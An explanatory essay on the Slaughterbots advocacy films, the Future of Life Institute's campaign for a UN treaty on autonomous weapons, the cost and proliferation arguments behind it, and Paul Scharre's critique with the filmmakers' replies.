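# The Slaughterbots films and the argument over cheap autonomous weapons

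## What are the Slaughterbots films, and why were they made?

*Slaughterbots* is a short film about palm-sized flying robots that find and kill particular people. It came out on 13 November 2017 and runs just under eight minutes. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for it and speaks at its end. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, paid for it and released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in 2021. Both films are fiction, and their makers wanted governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva to negotiate a treaty against weapons that choose their own human targets. Some defence analysts, above all Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thought the scenario was misleading.

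### The weapons and the forum

Once launched, an autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Russell (2022), in an essay on his years of campaigning, compares it to a chess program. People write and start the program, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up after launch, which its operator could not have known beforehand. It does not need consciousness or ill will to do this.

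With a remotely piloted drone, unlike an autonomous weapon, a person steers it and decides when it attacks, perhaps from thousands of miles away. People commonly call both "drones", and the films' critics and admirers often do the same.

The machines in the first film are microdrones, flying robots small enough to fit in a hand. They operate as a swarm, meaning that they coordinate with one another and are not just launched together. Defence planners call a weapon attritable if it is cheap enough that its owner can accept losing it. They use the term affordable mass for military strength sought through large numbers of cheap weapons instead of a few costly ones.

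The films' first audience was diplomats. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to a University of Ottawa summary. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it since 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on them, and more than 70 countries took part in its meeting of 13–17 November 2017, according to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). The CCW acts by consensus, so a treaty negotiated there needs the agreement of the governments that are developing the weapons.

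### The 2017 film

The film opens with a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows a live audience a microdrone that performs a few tricks and then destroys a mannequin's head. He argues that humans are unreliable killers because they "get emotional, disobey orders, aim high" (quoted by The Next Web), and that the weapons should make the decisions instead. He also claims that nuclear weapons are now obsolete.

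He then shows a swarm descending on a city and says that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half the city. "The bad half," he adds, according to Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet*. A profile on the screen lists traits a customer might use to define the enemy: age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity.

Attackers who are never identified then use the weapons to kill a group of senators at the US Capitol, singling them out from their colleagues. Microdrones next hunt down students at a dozen universities, and CNN (2017) puts the deaths in the thousands. A newsreader reports that the search for a motive has turned to social media, where the victims had shared a video exposing corruption. The film cuts back to the executive, who is still selling the weapons. He explains that with data, a customer can find an enemy "even by a hashtag" and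 strike an evil ideology where it starts, and he points to his own head. The same precision he advertises allowed the attackers to kill those students and spare the people beside them.

Russell then appears as himself and says the film is "more than just speculation" because it shows the result of integrating and miniaturising technologies that already exist. He grants that AI could do enormous good, even in defence, but says that letting machines choose to kill humans would devastate security and freedom, and that the time to prevent it is running out. The weapon itself still had to be developed. CNN told its readers that such atrocities were not yet possible. Three weeks later, Russell told Lucien Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a weapon like the one on screen needed no research breakthroughs but would still take "a good engineering effort".

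### Why Russell wanted a film

Russell became involved in 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against "killer robots". In 2015 he addressed the CCW as an AI expert and, that summer, helped to launch an open letter calling for a ban. He became convinced that presentations would not win the argument. Journalists kept illustrating stories on autonomous weapons with the humanoid robots of the *Terminator* films, which led readers to dismiss the subject as science fiction or to think the danger was software becoming conscious and turning on its makers.

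Officials also pictured *Terminator* when they thought about autonomous weapons. Russell told Crowder that a very senior Defense Department official had assured him at a meeting, in all seriousness, that experts had ruled out autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the film's malevolent computer system. Russell reasoned that if this man had not understood the concern, probably nobody else had. He wanted to explain that a buyer can launch as many autonomous weapons as they can afford, because no weapon needs its own operator.

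He wrote a one-page treatment. By his account, he then happened to meet people who could produce a film, and they wrote and rewrote a script that used little of it. The product launch, the scene most viewers remember, was entirely the production company's idea. FLI provided the money once the script was roughly settled. The company, Space Digital, worked from the MediaCityUK complex in northern England. MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film ‘Slaughterbots’* gives a slightly different account, in which FLI approached the company directly. The crew shot in Edinburgh, Peterborough and at Hertfordshire University, and added 150 visual effects shots afterwards.

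Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one that rests in the executive's hand, so the film illustrates a claim about technology but does not demonstrate it. Russell writes that many of his AI colleagues nevertheless thought the product launch was real. The title also avoids the word "drones", which American officials disliked as a name for autonomous weapons because they did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks. Russell and the filmmakers considered dozens of alternatives before settling on "slaughterbots", which he thought the production team had coined.

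The film premiered in Geneva during the expert group's meeting, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups. Xconomy wrongly credited the Campaign with making the film. Russell recalls that Russia's ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### The 2021 sequel

FLI released *if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, two weeks before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, the periodic meeting where member states decide what to take up next. The sequel replaces the first film's salesman with a montage of invented news clips in which drones and gun-carrying robots kill protesters and police, assassinate scientists and help rob banks, according to Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021). The Next Web's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your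 neighborhood* (2021) describes another sequence showing mass killings at polling stations.

The emphasis had moved from war and political terror towards crime. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded FLI, told Axios that the weapons in the film would mostly "be used by civilians on civilians", because anything so small and cheap would spread.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also used the launch to answer people who had called the first film unrealistic. It wrote in its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), that since 2017 slaughterbots had been used on the battlefield and similar weapons were in development. This answers only part of the criticism, because FLI defines a slaughterbot as any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention, which includes machines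 much larger than the ones in the 2017 film. A few months later, Russell gave the example of a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, reported in Libya in 2020. Evidence that one such weapon had reached a war would show that autonomous attack was feasible, but not that swarms of palm-sized drones could kill half a city.

With the sequel, FLI asked states to adopt a new, legally binding treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, a position it took from the International Committee of the Red Cross. These antipersonnel weapons are distinct from those designed to attack vehicles, ships or radars. The 2017 campaign had called more broadly for a global ban on autonomous weapons, though Russell was already telling Crowder that a treaty might cover only antipersonnel weapons and not restrict autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. FLI's current policy page, *Autonomous Weapons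 Systems*, also calls for prohibiting weapons that are highly unpredictable and weapons that function beyond meaningful human control, and for regulating the rest.

### Who watched, and did it matter?

The first film had over 400,000 YouTube views in its initial release and more than 2 million by 22 December 2017, when CNAS (2017) posted an extract from Scharre's critique. In November 2021, FLI put the figure at over 70 million. YouTube alone is unlikely to account for that number, since *Real Life Terminators* (Blaxell, 2022) found nearly three and a half million views there in August 2022. FLI presumably added other platforms and reposted copies, but its release has no breakdown. *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) reported that the sequel had more than 10 million viewers across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter within about three weeks.

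Reviewers mostly found the first film frightening and well made. CNN called it perhaps "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017", and also "a sensationalistic turn" by campaigners who had until then relied on open letters and academic language. In the 2015 letter, they had written of "armed quadcopters" rather than "slaughterbots". In a debate between two academics on the website The Conversation, one warned that over-dramatic films might cause panic where calm discussion was needed, while Steve Wright, a politics scholar at Leeds Beckett University who belonged to a campaign for robot arms control, welcomed a wake-up call. Digital Trends' *‘Slaughterbots’ video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* reported that the chair of the Geneva meeting, India's ambassador Amandeep Gill, announced that "the robots are not taking over the world". He was responding to the idea of Skynet,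 which Russell had hoped to dispel.

It is much less clear that the films changed anyone's mind than that people watched them. The closest thing to evidence is a series of polls by Ipsos for Human Rights Watch. In January 2017, ten months before the first film, 56% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. In late 2018 the figure was 61% across 26 countries (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of*, 2019).

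The film could explain the rise, but so could almost anything else that happened in those two years, including the rest of the campaign. Opposition then stopped rising, although the film was still online. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found it still at 61%, now across 28 countries, in a poll that closed in January 2021. Among opponents, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% feared technical failures. The reasons Ipsos reported did not include killing on a mass scale, the danger Russell had made the film to explain.

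Nobody appears to have tested the films' effect by showing one to some people and not to others, then comparing their views. A preregistered experiment on a different video gives some reason for caution about how persuasive they are. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions of a foreign-policy scenario. The video shifted policy preferences no more than a long plain text did, though both shifted them more than a short one. A professionally made advocacy film may well have a larger effect, but its main advantage over an essay could simply be that millions of people will watch it to the end.

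There is little evidence that the films affected policy. Common Dreams reported that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the states calling for an outright ban during the week of the premiere, bringing the total to 22, but it did not link their decision to the film. States at the meeting agreed only to keep talking. By November 2021, Amnesty International (2021) counted 66 states in favour of a new legally binding framework, a looser demand than a ban. The Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and a large coalition of campaigners had been pressing the same governments throughout, so it is impossible to tell how much the films contributed to that growth. Jones acknowledged that the expert group that met just after the sequel's release reached no consensus of any kind.

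Russell reports that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace Terminators in press illustrations, a change he had set out to bring about. This is his own impression rather than a count. On the larger aim, he wrote in 2022 that policy advocacy, public outreach and expert consensus-building had "all yielded little progress so far".

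## How did AI safety advocates argue that cheap autonomous drones could kill on a mass scale?

Russell calls the weapon in *Slaughterbots* a scalable weapon of mass destruction, because its killing power grows with the number bought. The argument that he and FLI have put together since 2015 has five steps:

1. A piloted drone needs a person to operate it, so a group can attack with only as many drones as it has pilots for.
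2. An autonomous weapon needs no operator after launch, which removes that limit.
3. Small weapons of this kind would be cheap to make in large numbers.
4. A few people with enough money could therefore launch tens of thousands of them.
5. Whatever militaries mass-produce will spread to other states, armed groups and criminals.

If all of these claims are right, a small group could one day kill as many people as an army can. The disputes are mostly about what happens between buying a weapon and killing someone with it, and about who would end up owning such weapons.

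### Why the number of pilots matters

Russell takes the idea of scalability from computing. He told Crowder that Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software contains a loop like "for i = 1 to 1 billion, do", and the company can always buy more hardware to run it on. Once people hand the decision to kill to a machine, he said, "you can have as much death as you want". In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, he called scalability "a logical consequence of autonomy".

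Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms and terrorism, explained on the same podcast why one person would struggle to supervise many piloted drones. A security guard can watch 50 video feeds because almost nothing happens on them. In a battle, an operator can follow far fewer feeds because the drones are moving, people come and go, and the enemy is trying to hide.

The same point came up in an early exchange among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. In the comments on a 2017 forum post by Kyle Bogosian, who opposed campaigning against autonomous weapons, one participant objected that a bullet costs about 25 cents, far less than any drone. Another replied that the main cost of shooting someone is the labour, which autonomy reduces.

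Russell concedes that autonomy doesn't matter for small attacks. He told Crowder that human pilots were still more effective in 2017, and that anyone launching only a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots". Autonomy becomes necessary when the attacker wants to launch tens of thousands. A deadly attack with a handful of drones would therefore not support his claim, even if the drones were autonomous.

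The concession also shaped the treaty he wanted. Chemical weapons are easy to make in small amounts, but he credited the Chemical Weapons Convention with keeping large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to find out who is placing large orders. He thought drone manufacturers could do the same.

### What would $25 million buy?

Two weeks after the premiere, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2017) estimated in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* that, with a $10 million budget, he could manufacture the weapon for roughly $200 a unit if he made enough of them. He had relevant experience from running a company that developed cheap autonomous drones, but he had not built the weapon and called his figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

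At $200 each, the film's $25 million order would buy 125,000 weapons. If the buyer also paid the $10 million in start-up costs, the remaining $15 million would buy 75,000. The number would be lower still if a real StratoEnergetics charged enough to make a profit, since Weaver estimated only what the weapon costs to make.

This figure counts weapons, but the film's executive was promising deaths. Even 125,000 weapons could kill half of a city of 250,000 only if every one worked, reached a different person and killed them. The calculation excludes weapons that malfunction, fail to get to where people are, or are stopped by defenders. If half the weapons get past each of these three obstacles, 15,625 are left. If a tenth get past each, 125 are left. These fractions are only illustrations, but they show that the purchase price alone is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

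Russell told Crowder that a weapon that worked half the time "would be fine", since a buyer can make up for failures by ordering more. This reasoning holds when drones fail independently of one another. It is less convincing for defences, because a measure that defeats one drone may also defeat thousands of identical ones.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, later supplied some of the missing figures by assumption. He assumed that each weapon cost $100, that half of them succeeded, and that delivery doubled the total cost. This gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He gave no test data for the 50% success rate, which has to account for both malfunctions and everything a defender might do.

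Three researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, compared Aguirre's figures with the alternatives open to a government. Published estimates of the cost of a North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, so a $40 million swarm would not clearly be cheaper, though a state might find it easier to obtain because it needs no fissile material. They also doubted that anyone could make enough of the weapons. According to a 2019 industry forecast, militaries worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast and the part of their case that relied on it obsolete. But the researchers had also noted that consumers bought around 5 million drones in 2020, and accepted that a determined state could expand production.

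They concluded that swarms might cause mass casualties in a city but were unlikely, in the near term, to kill a million people across several regions, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They thought that using AI in and around nuclear weapons was considerably more likely to cause such a catastrophe.

More recent battlefield costs look closer to Aguirre's. *What happens when war gets automated?*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000. Human pilots fly most of those drones, so the figure supports the claim that the hardware is cheap but doesn't test the claim that drones can do without operators.

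Weaver accepted the film's technical premise but drew a different conclusion. He feared that autonomous weapons were inevitable, so he wanted governments to fund research into protecting civilians. The American military was already working on defending convoys against swarms, but city police cannot fire lasers or bullets in a crowded street, and they would consider a million-dollar system outrageously expensive. He suggested that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security fund many small projects, so that manufacturers could quickly produce safe, cheap defences when needed.

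### Would the weapons spread?

Two years before the film, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already argued that autonomous weapons would spread to more states and to armed groups. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead, an arms race would follow and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that because these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare and costly materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. An early count by Stop Killer Robots (2015) listed 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The total is now above 34,000.

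The letter argues that autonomous weapons would be cheap and would spread, but it does not mention that the need for human operators limits the size of an attack. The uses it lists, such as assassination and the killing of a particular ethnic group, depend on the weapon's ability to pick out its victims. Russell's idea that numbers alone could make these weapons a means of mass destruction became prominent with the film.

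In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed the film with its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. At launch, FLI (2018) counted over 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals as signatories. The pledge warns that autonomous weapons could remove the "risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing, so an attacker might expect to escape blame, and that one group acting alone could set off an arms race that existing institutions could not manage. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, told Gizmodo that the military powers developing the weapons might end up handing their power to "non-state actors and fringe groups".

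On its later campaign website, the Future of Life Institute argues in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* that proliferation makes it more likely that large quantities of these weapons will reach someone who wants to wreak havoc, and that scalability "empowers that individual".

Russell's main evidence that the weapons would spread is the history of small arms. On the 2021 podcast he said that private individuals own 75 million Kalashnikovs, and called it "completely naive" to think that millions of swarm weapons would stay with well-trained Western armies. Kallenborn agreed about small quadcopters but expected some swarms, such as those that combine large ground vehicles with other advanced systems, to spread much less. He also pointed out that rich and determined groups often fail with difficult weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had resources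 he put at about a billion dollars, but its biological weapons programme failed. Russell replied that the sect had to make its own weapons because no company sells biological ones, whereas companies already advertise autonomous weapons.

That is a good answer to the point about expertise, but the Kalashnikov comparison is weaker than it seems because those 75 million rifles are scattered among millions of owners. If autonomous weapons spread in the same way, most armed groups would have a few dozen, and Russell has said that a group with a few dozen might as well use pilots. The mass-killing scenario requires one buyer to get tens of thousands, probably through a large sale, a theft from a military stockpile or help from a government.

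Founders Pledge reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 75% chance that slaughterbots would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. This forecast does not settle the matter either, because although 50 deaths would be an atrocity, human pilots could also kill that many people.

### A trial run for governing AI

Many of the people who took up this cause worried mainly about existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They were especially concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Aguirre wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) for readers who shared that concern but doubted that drones deserved their attention. He argued that controlling these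 weapons would be practice for controlling AGI.

He saw the same difficulties in both: governments are tempted to neglect safety because they fear coming second, much of the work is secret, and the systems may behave in ways their makers did not predict. But he thought autonomous weapons were the easier case, since most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies yet made money from the kinds a treaty might prohibit. An agreement would also give governments a precedent and some experience. Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's advocacy on the subject, said on the 2021 podcast that "we are completely toast" if the world could not agree that AI should not kill people on the basis of sensor data.

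Aguirre also thought that autonomous weapons would make nuclear war more likely, and that even a tiny increase in that risk would outweigh the soldiers' lives they saved. If machines replace *N* soldiers who would otherwise die, but raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people from *p* to *q*, expected deaths rise when (*q* − *p*) × *M* is greater than *N*. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion deaths, both within the ranges he used, any increase above one in 20,000 raises expected deaths.

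The weak point in Aguirre's arithmetic is its assumption that the probability rises. The arithmetic shows how much depends on that assumption but cannot test it. Bogosian had already argued that the probability might fall, because a government can accept compensation for wrecked machines much more easily than for dead soldiers. Faster weapons could instead raise it by leaving commanders less time to stop a clash from growing.

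Scharre, the film's best-known critic, accepted part of the case for a trial run. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he said the stakes might be big but were "certainly not existential", unless someone connected autonomy to nuclear launch decisions, which he called "basically nuts". But he thought people worried about advanced AI had good reason to want some agreement on autonomous weapons, even if the particular rules did not matter much. Diplomats, scientists and soldiers would get to know one another and build what he called "institutional muscle memory". He pointed out that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had grown out of relationships formed in earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

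One can therefore accept the argument about precedent without fearing slaughterbots. Scharre told the podcast that he did not share Russell's concerns about small antipersonnel weapons. He agreed that the technology was feasible but disagreed about how societies would respond.

Others in the AI safety community doubted that the practice would be useful. A reader called Ben, commenting on Aguirre's essay, thought there was a more than 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, where a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. He also worried that a weak agreement would use up countries' and companies' goodwill towards global rules. Aguirre replied that nobody knew where AGI would come from, so it made sense to prepare for several possibilities. He also thought that one agreement usually makes the next easier.

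There is now some evidence for both views. Private companies are building the leading AI systems, as Ben thought they might. But those companies now face the issue of autonomous weapons too. Founders Pledge notes that a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic centred on Anthropic's policy against letting AI kill without a human involved.

A second commenter, Oliver, objected to FLI's methods. He thought that most new regulation did more harm than good, and the viral videos and strong rhetoric gave him little confidence that FLI had seriously asked whether regulation would work here. Aguirre answered that armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever campaigners do, so the choice is between policies. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the videos, because a film designed to alarm people is a poor way to find out whether a treaty would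 help, even if it wins support for one.

Turchin reports in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that critics also thought the film distracted people from the real danger, AI that improves itself without limit. Turchin thought autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk only under certain conditions, one of which was that AGI arrived late compared with progress in narrower AI and manufacturing. Bogosian went further and argued that military use could benefit AI safety. Armed forces would test their systems under unusually strict requirements, and researchers could apply the lessons elsewhere.

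### The argument in 2026

In July 2026 Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, restated the case in light of the war in Ukraine. He asked why people still fly most of the drones if autonomous weapons are so close. He answered that a weapon on a battlefield needs good judgement, because it has to tell enemies from friends and cope with camouflage and decoys. An attacker who does not care which civilians die can use a much less capable weapon, so Choussat argued that weapons for indiscriminate killing could arrive before good autonomous weapons for soldiers.

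This differs from the film, where the weapons were frightening because they were precise. It also removes a common reason for reassurance, because even if reliable military targeting is slow to develop, the danger to civilians could arrive sooner.

Choussat is more pessimistic than Russell about controlling supply. Russell's model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, relies on companies noticing suspicious orders. Choussat points out that drones have legitimate civilian and military uses and contain ordinary consumer components, so regulators have no clear point at which to intervene. Sanctions on semiconductors have not stopped Russia from making drones in quantity. He still calls for both non-proliferation policies and spending on defence, arguing that they work only if governments start before the threat is real. But his account of the supply chain suggests that non-proliferation would be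 hard to carry out.

Some readers objected that people who want to kill indiscriminately already have cheaper and simpler ways to do it than a swarm. Choussat replied that a swarm would be attractive mainly as a threat. A weak state with plenty of ordinary munitions cannot credibly threaten a large share of a city's population, but a large swarm might let it do so. He wrote that chemical weapons invite extreme retaliation and cannot threaten a whole city, while biological weapons endanger the country that uses them. The great powers would gain little from swarms because they already have nuclear deterrents.

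This is a plausible explanation of why a government might want such weapons, but it shifts the argument from the film's small, anonymous group of attackers to states, which Choussat considers the most likely buyers. States have factories and budgets, but also territory that an enemy can strike in return. One reader concluded that swarms might mostly help weak countries defend themselves, as nuclear weapons have arguably done. Choussat replied that nuclear restraint has owed a good deal to luck and to how hard the bombs are to make, and that if many more groups or countries owned such a weapon, one of them would eventually use it. He also thinks terrorist groups could obtain large quantities through smuggling or from a state sponsor. They could then carry out an attack like the film's, but only after a government had built the weapons.

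## What did Paul Scharre object, and how did the film's makers reply?

Paul Scharre thought *Slaughterbots* was good propaganda but a poor argument for banning autonomous weapons. He had served in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger, and from 2009 to 2012 he led the Defense Department working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. By 2017 he was running the technology programme at CNAS, a Washington think tank, and had written *Counter-Swarm* (2015), a guide to defeating robotic swarms.

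Scharre published his criticism in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December 2017. Russell replied there a month later with Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, both FLI co-founders, and Ariel Conn, who ran FLI's media work. Scharre answered them on 1 February 2018.

In the opening of his article, which CNAS posted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" and said that its slick production hid leaps of logic. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of what the film assumes:

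- governments will mass-produce microdrones for use as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The film's story depends on all four, but the wider warning does not. If a government itself used the weapons on civilians, it would not matter whether terrorists could obtain them or organise an attack.

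### What both sides accepted

Scharre did not deny that someone could build the weapon. In his last contribution, which CNAS (2018) excerpted, he wrote that people can agree on what is technologically feasible and still disagree about what will come of it. He attributed such disagreements to politics and the way "human institutions react to technology", as well as to engineering. Russell reasoned from the weapon to the number of people it could kill, while Scharre wanted to know what armies, police forces and ordinary people would do once they saw it coming.

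Two outside assessments from the time dealt mainly with the technology. On 14 December 2017 *The Economist* compared the film with American military research on tiny robots. Drones could not yet coordinate as they do in the film, but the magazine expected the idea to seem "a lot less fictional" by 2022, when one of the research programmes was due to end. It also doubted that arms control could prevent the weapons. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested the film's method of killing on a model of a head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival.

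The Swiss result shows that a machine that small can kill. It does little to answer Scharre's objections, because the test did not involve thousands of drones or a city defending itself.

### Would governments mass-produce them?

Scharre saw no evidence that governments were planning to mass-produce small drones to kill civilians. He argued that the autonomous weapons in development were mostly large systems meant for fighting other armed forces, and could not easily carry out the attacks shown in the film.

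Russell and his co-authors replied that they "and many other experts" still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They argued that an ordinary arms race, of the kind FLI's 2015 letter had predicted, would be enough, even if no government planned a massacre. A government that had bought 100,000 antipersonnel weapons for a war could later turn them on civilians.

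Scharre's earlier work gives this reply some support. The Nation (2024) describes him as an early enthusiast of military swarms and quotes his 2014 prediction that future forces would fight "with greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed". He expected armed forces to want large numbers of robots. But a military swarm can consist of boats, aircraft or ground vehicles, most of which would be badly suited to hunting individuals through a city.

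Military purchases could settle the dispute. The relevant figure is a state's purchases of small weapons that can select people as targets without a human decision. A large order for piloted drones would show that factories can produce the hardware, but not that any government wants the weapon in the film.

### Is there a defence?

People in the film cry that they cannot defend themselves, which Scharre called farce. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already developing means to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" or otherwise stop small drones. He thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the film's microdrones. The film shows drones getting past walls, and his answer was layered defence, in which one protection stops what another misses.

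He also argued that the film scaled up the attack but did not show people taking stronger precautions against it. In his view, people will not put up with much inconvenience to guard against an occasional small drone attack, just as they do not wear body armour in case of a mass shooting. They would put up with more if an enemy country had hundreds of thousands of drones capable of wiping out a city.

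This is his best point, because Russell's arithmetic leaves out anything the victims might do to protect themselves. But it holds only if people get a warning. They might get one if a rival state built up a large arsenal over several years, since intelligence agencies would probably notice, but they might not if the first attack came from a group nobody was watching. Wire also protects only the people behind it, and having to stay indoors would itself be a great loss.

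We also can't tell how many people will still die just from knowing that a countermeasure exists. Soldiers in the First World War had trenches and helmets, but machine guns still killed enormous numbers of them. And as Weaver had pointed out, city police lacked affordable defences.

Scharre later qualified part of his list. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre (2024) explained that defenders in Ukraine jam the link between a drone and its pilot, or find and attack the pilot. An autonomous drone has no pilot and does not need the link, so defenders have to locate and destroy the drone itself. Some of the defences that work best against today's piloted drones would therefore be much less useful against the weapon in the film.

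Deciding the argument would require trials in which defenders, using equipment a city could afford, face large numbers of autonomous drones in a built-up area. Shooting down one drone on a test range would not be enough, and neither would protecting a military base whose occupants have trained for the attack.

### Could governments keep them from terrorists?

Scharre thought governments could keep most military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands. He was much less confident about home-made ones, writing that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". He compared the problem to terrorists using cars to ram crowds.

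Scharre expected terrorists to have autonomous weapons of some kind, but he doubted that they would have many good ones. Russell cites the tens of millions of Kalashnikovs in private hands as an example of what happens to cheap weapons once armies buy them in bulk.

Both sides have precedents, since rifles have spread almost everywhere and nuclear weapons have not reached terrorists. A microdrone's price would make it more like the rifle. But the film's attackers need a very large stock in one place, so evidence about the size of thefts and illicit sales would be more useful than a count of the groups that own at least one autonomous weapon.

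### Could terrorists launch thousands at once?

In his final article, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) described two new attacks by armed groups, one by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and another by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected such attacks to become larger and more autonomous, but he did not think non-state groups were likely to reach a scale at which their drones could reasonably be called weapons of mass destruction.

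Russell would answer that autonomy takes over much of the coordination. This is a strong reply about what happens after launch, but software does not make or hide the weapons. Before launch, the group would still have to pay for them, store them and move them without anyone noticing, and going from 13 drones to 10,000 means handling more than 700 times as many.

The test is how many autonomous weapons a group can launch in one attack without a government's help. Attacks by a state's proxies would be weaker evidence, because the state may have done the difficult work.

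### Does a swarm count as a weapon of mass destruction?

Much of the exchange was about whether the film's drones should be called weapons of mass destruction. Scharre thought they should not, because chicken wire could defeat them. That standard seems too strict, because governments have long counted chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction, even though gas masks protect people against many of them.

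Kallenborn, a drone swarm analyst who discussed the question with Russell on the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast, has argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms do count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could cause harm on a mass scale and their users could not control them well enough to spare civilians. The second reason fits badly with Russell's film, in which the weapons kill exactly the people their users choose.

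The label "weapon of mass destruction" may not be worth much argument. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had dropped it from his series of books on proliferation more than a decade earlier. Cirincione (2005) explained that it groups together weapons that differ greatly in how deadly they are, how hard they are to get and how well people can protect themselves. Scharre and the filmmakers disagreed about microdrones on the same three points, and applying the label to a swarm would not settle any of them.

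### Would a ban have stopped the attack in the film?

Scharre thought a treaty was the wrong remedy even for someone who found the film convincing. He argued a treaty would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons at home. He also doubted it would cover the film's drones, which he called "actually fairly discriminate".

Whether a treaty would cover weapons like those in the film depends on how governments write it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a ban that only repeated this rule could miss a weapon that recognises its victims. A ban on weapons that select human targets without a human decision would cover it, however accurate it was. The antipersonnel ban that FLI requested in 2021 takes this second approach. It would still allow the automatic defences that many armed forces already use against incoming missiles, which Russell does not count as lethal autonomous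 weapons because they don't target people.

The objection about home-made weapons is harder to answer. Russell accepts that a treaty would not prevent every small attack, but he wants one that prevents very large ones. He and his co-authors wrote that Scharre's view of bans was "inconsistent with the historical record". Russell's favourite example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he credits with keeping large quantities of chemical weapons off the market even though the chemistry is simple.

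### How good is the comparison with chemical weapons?

The chemical weapons ban shows that a ban can be worthwhile even if determined people can break it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) count it among the more successful, despite violations. Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people in Syria, but most states have not used it in war. If an autonomous weapons treaty worked as well, Scharre's point about home-made weapons would be true but would not be a good reason to reject the treaty.

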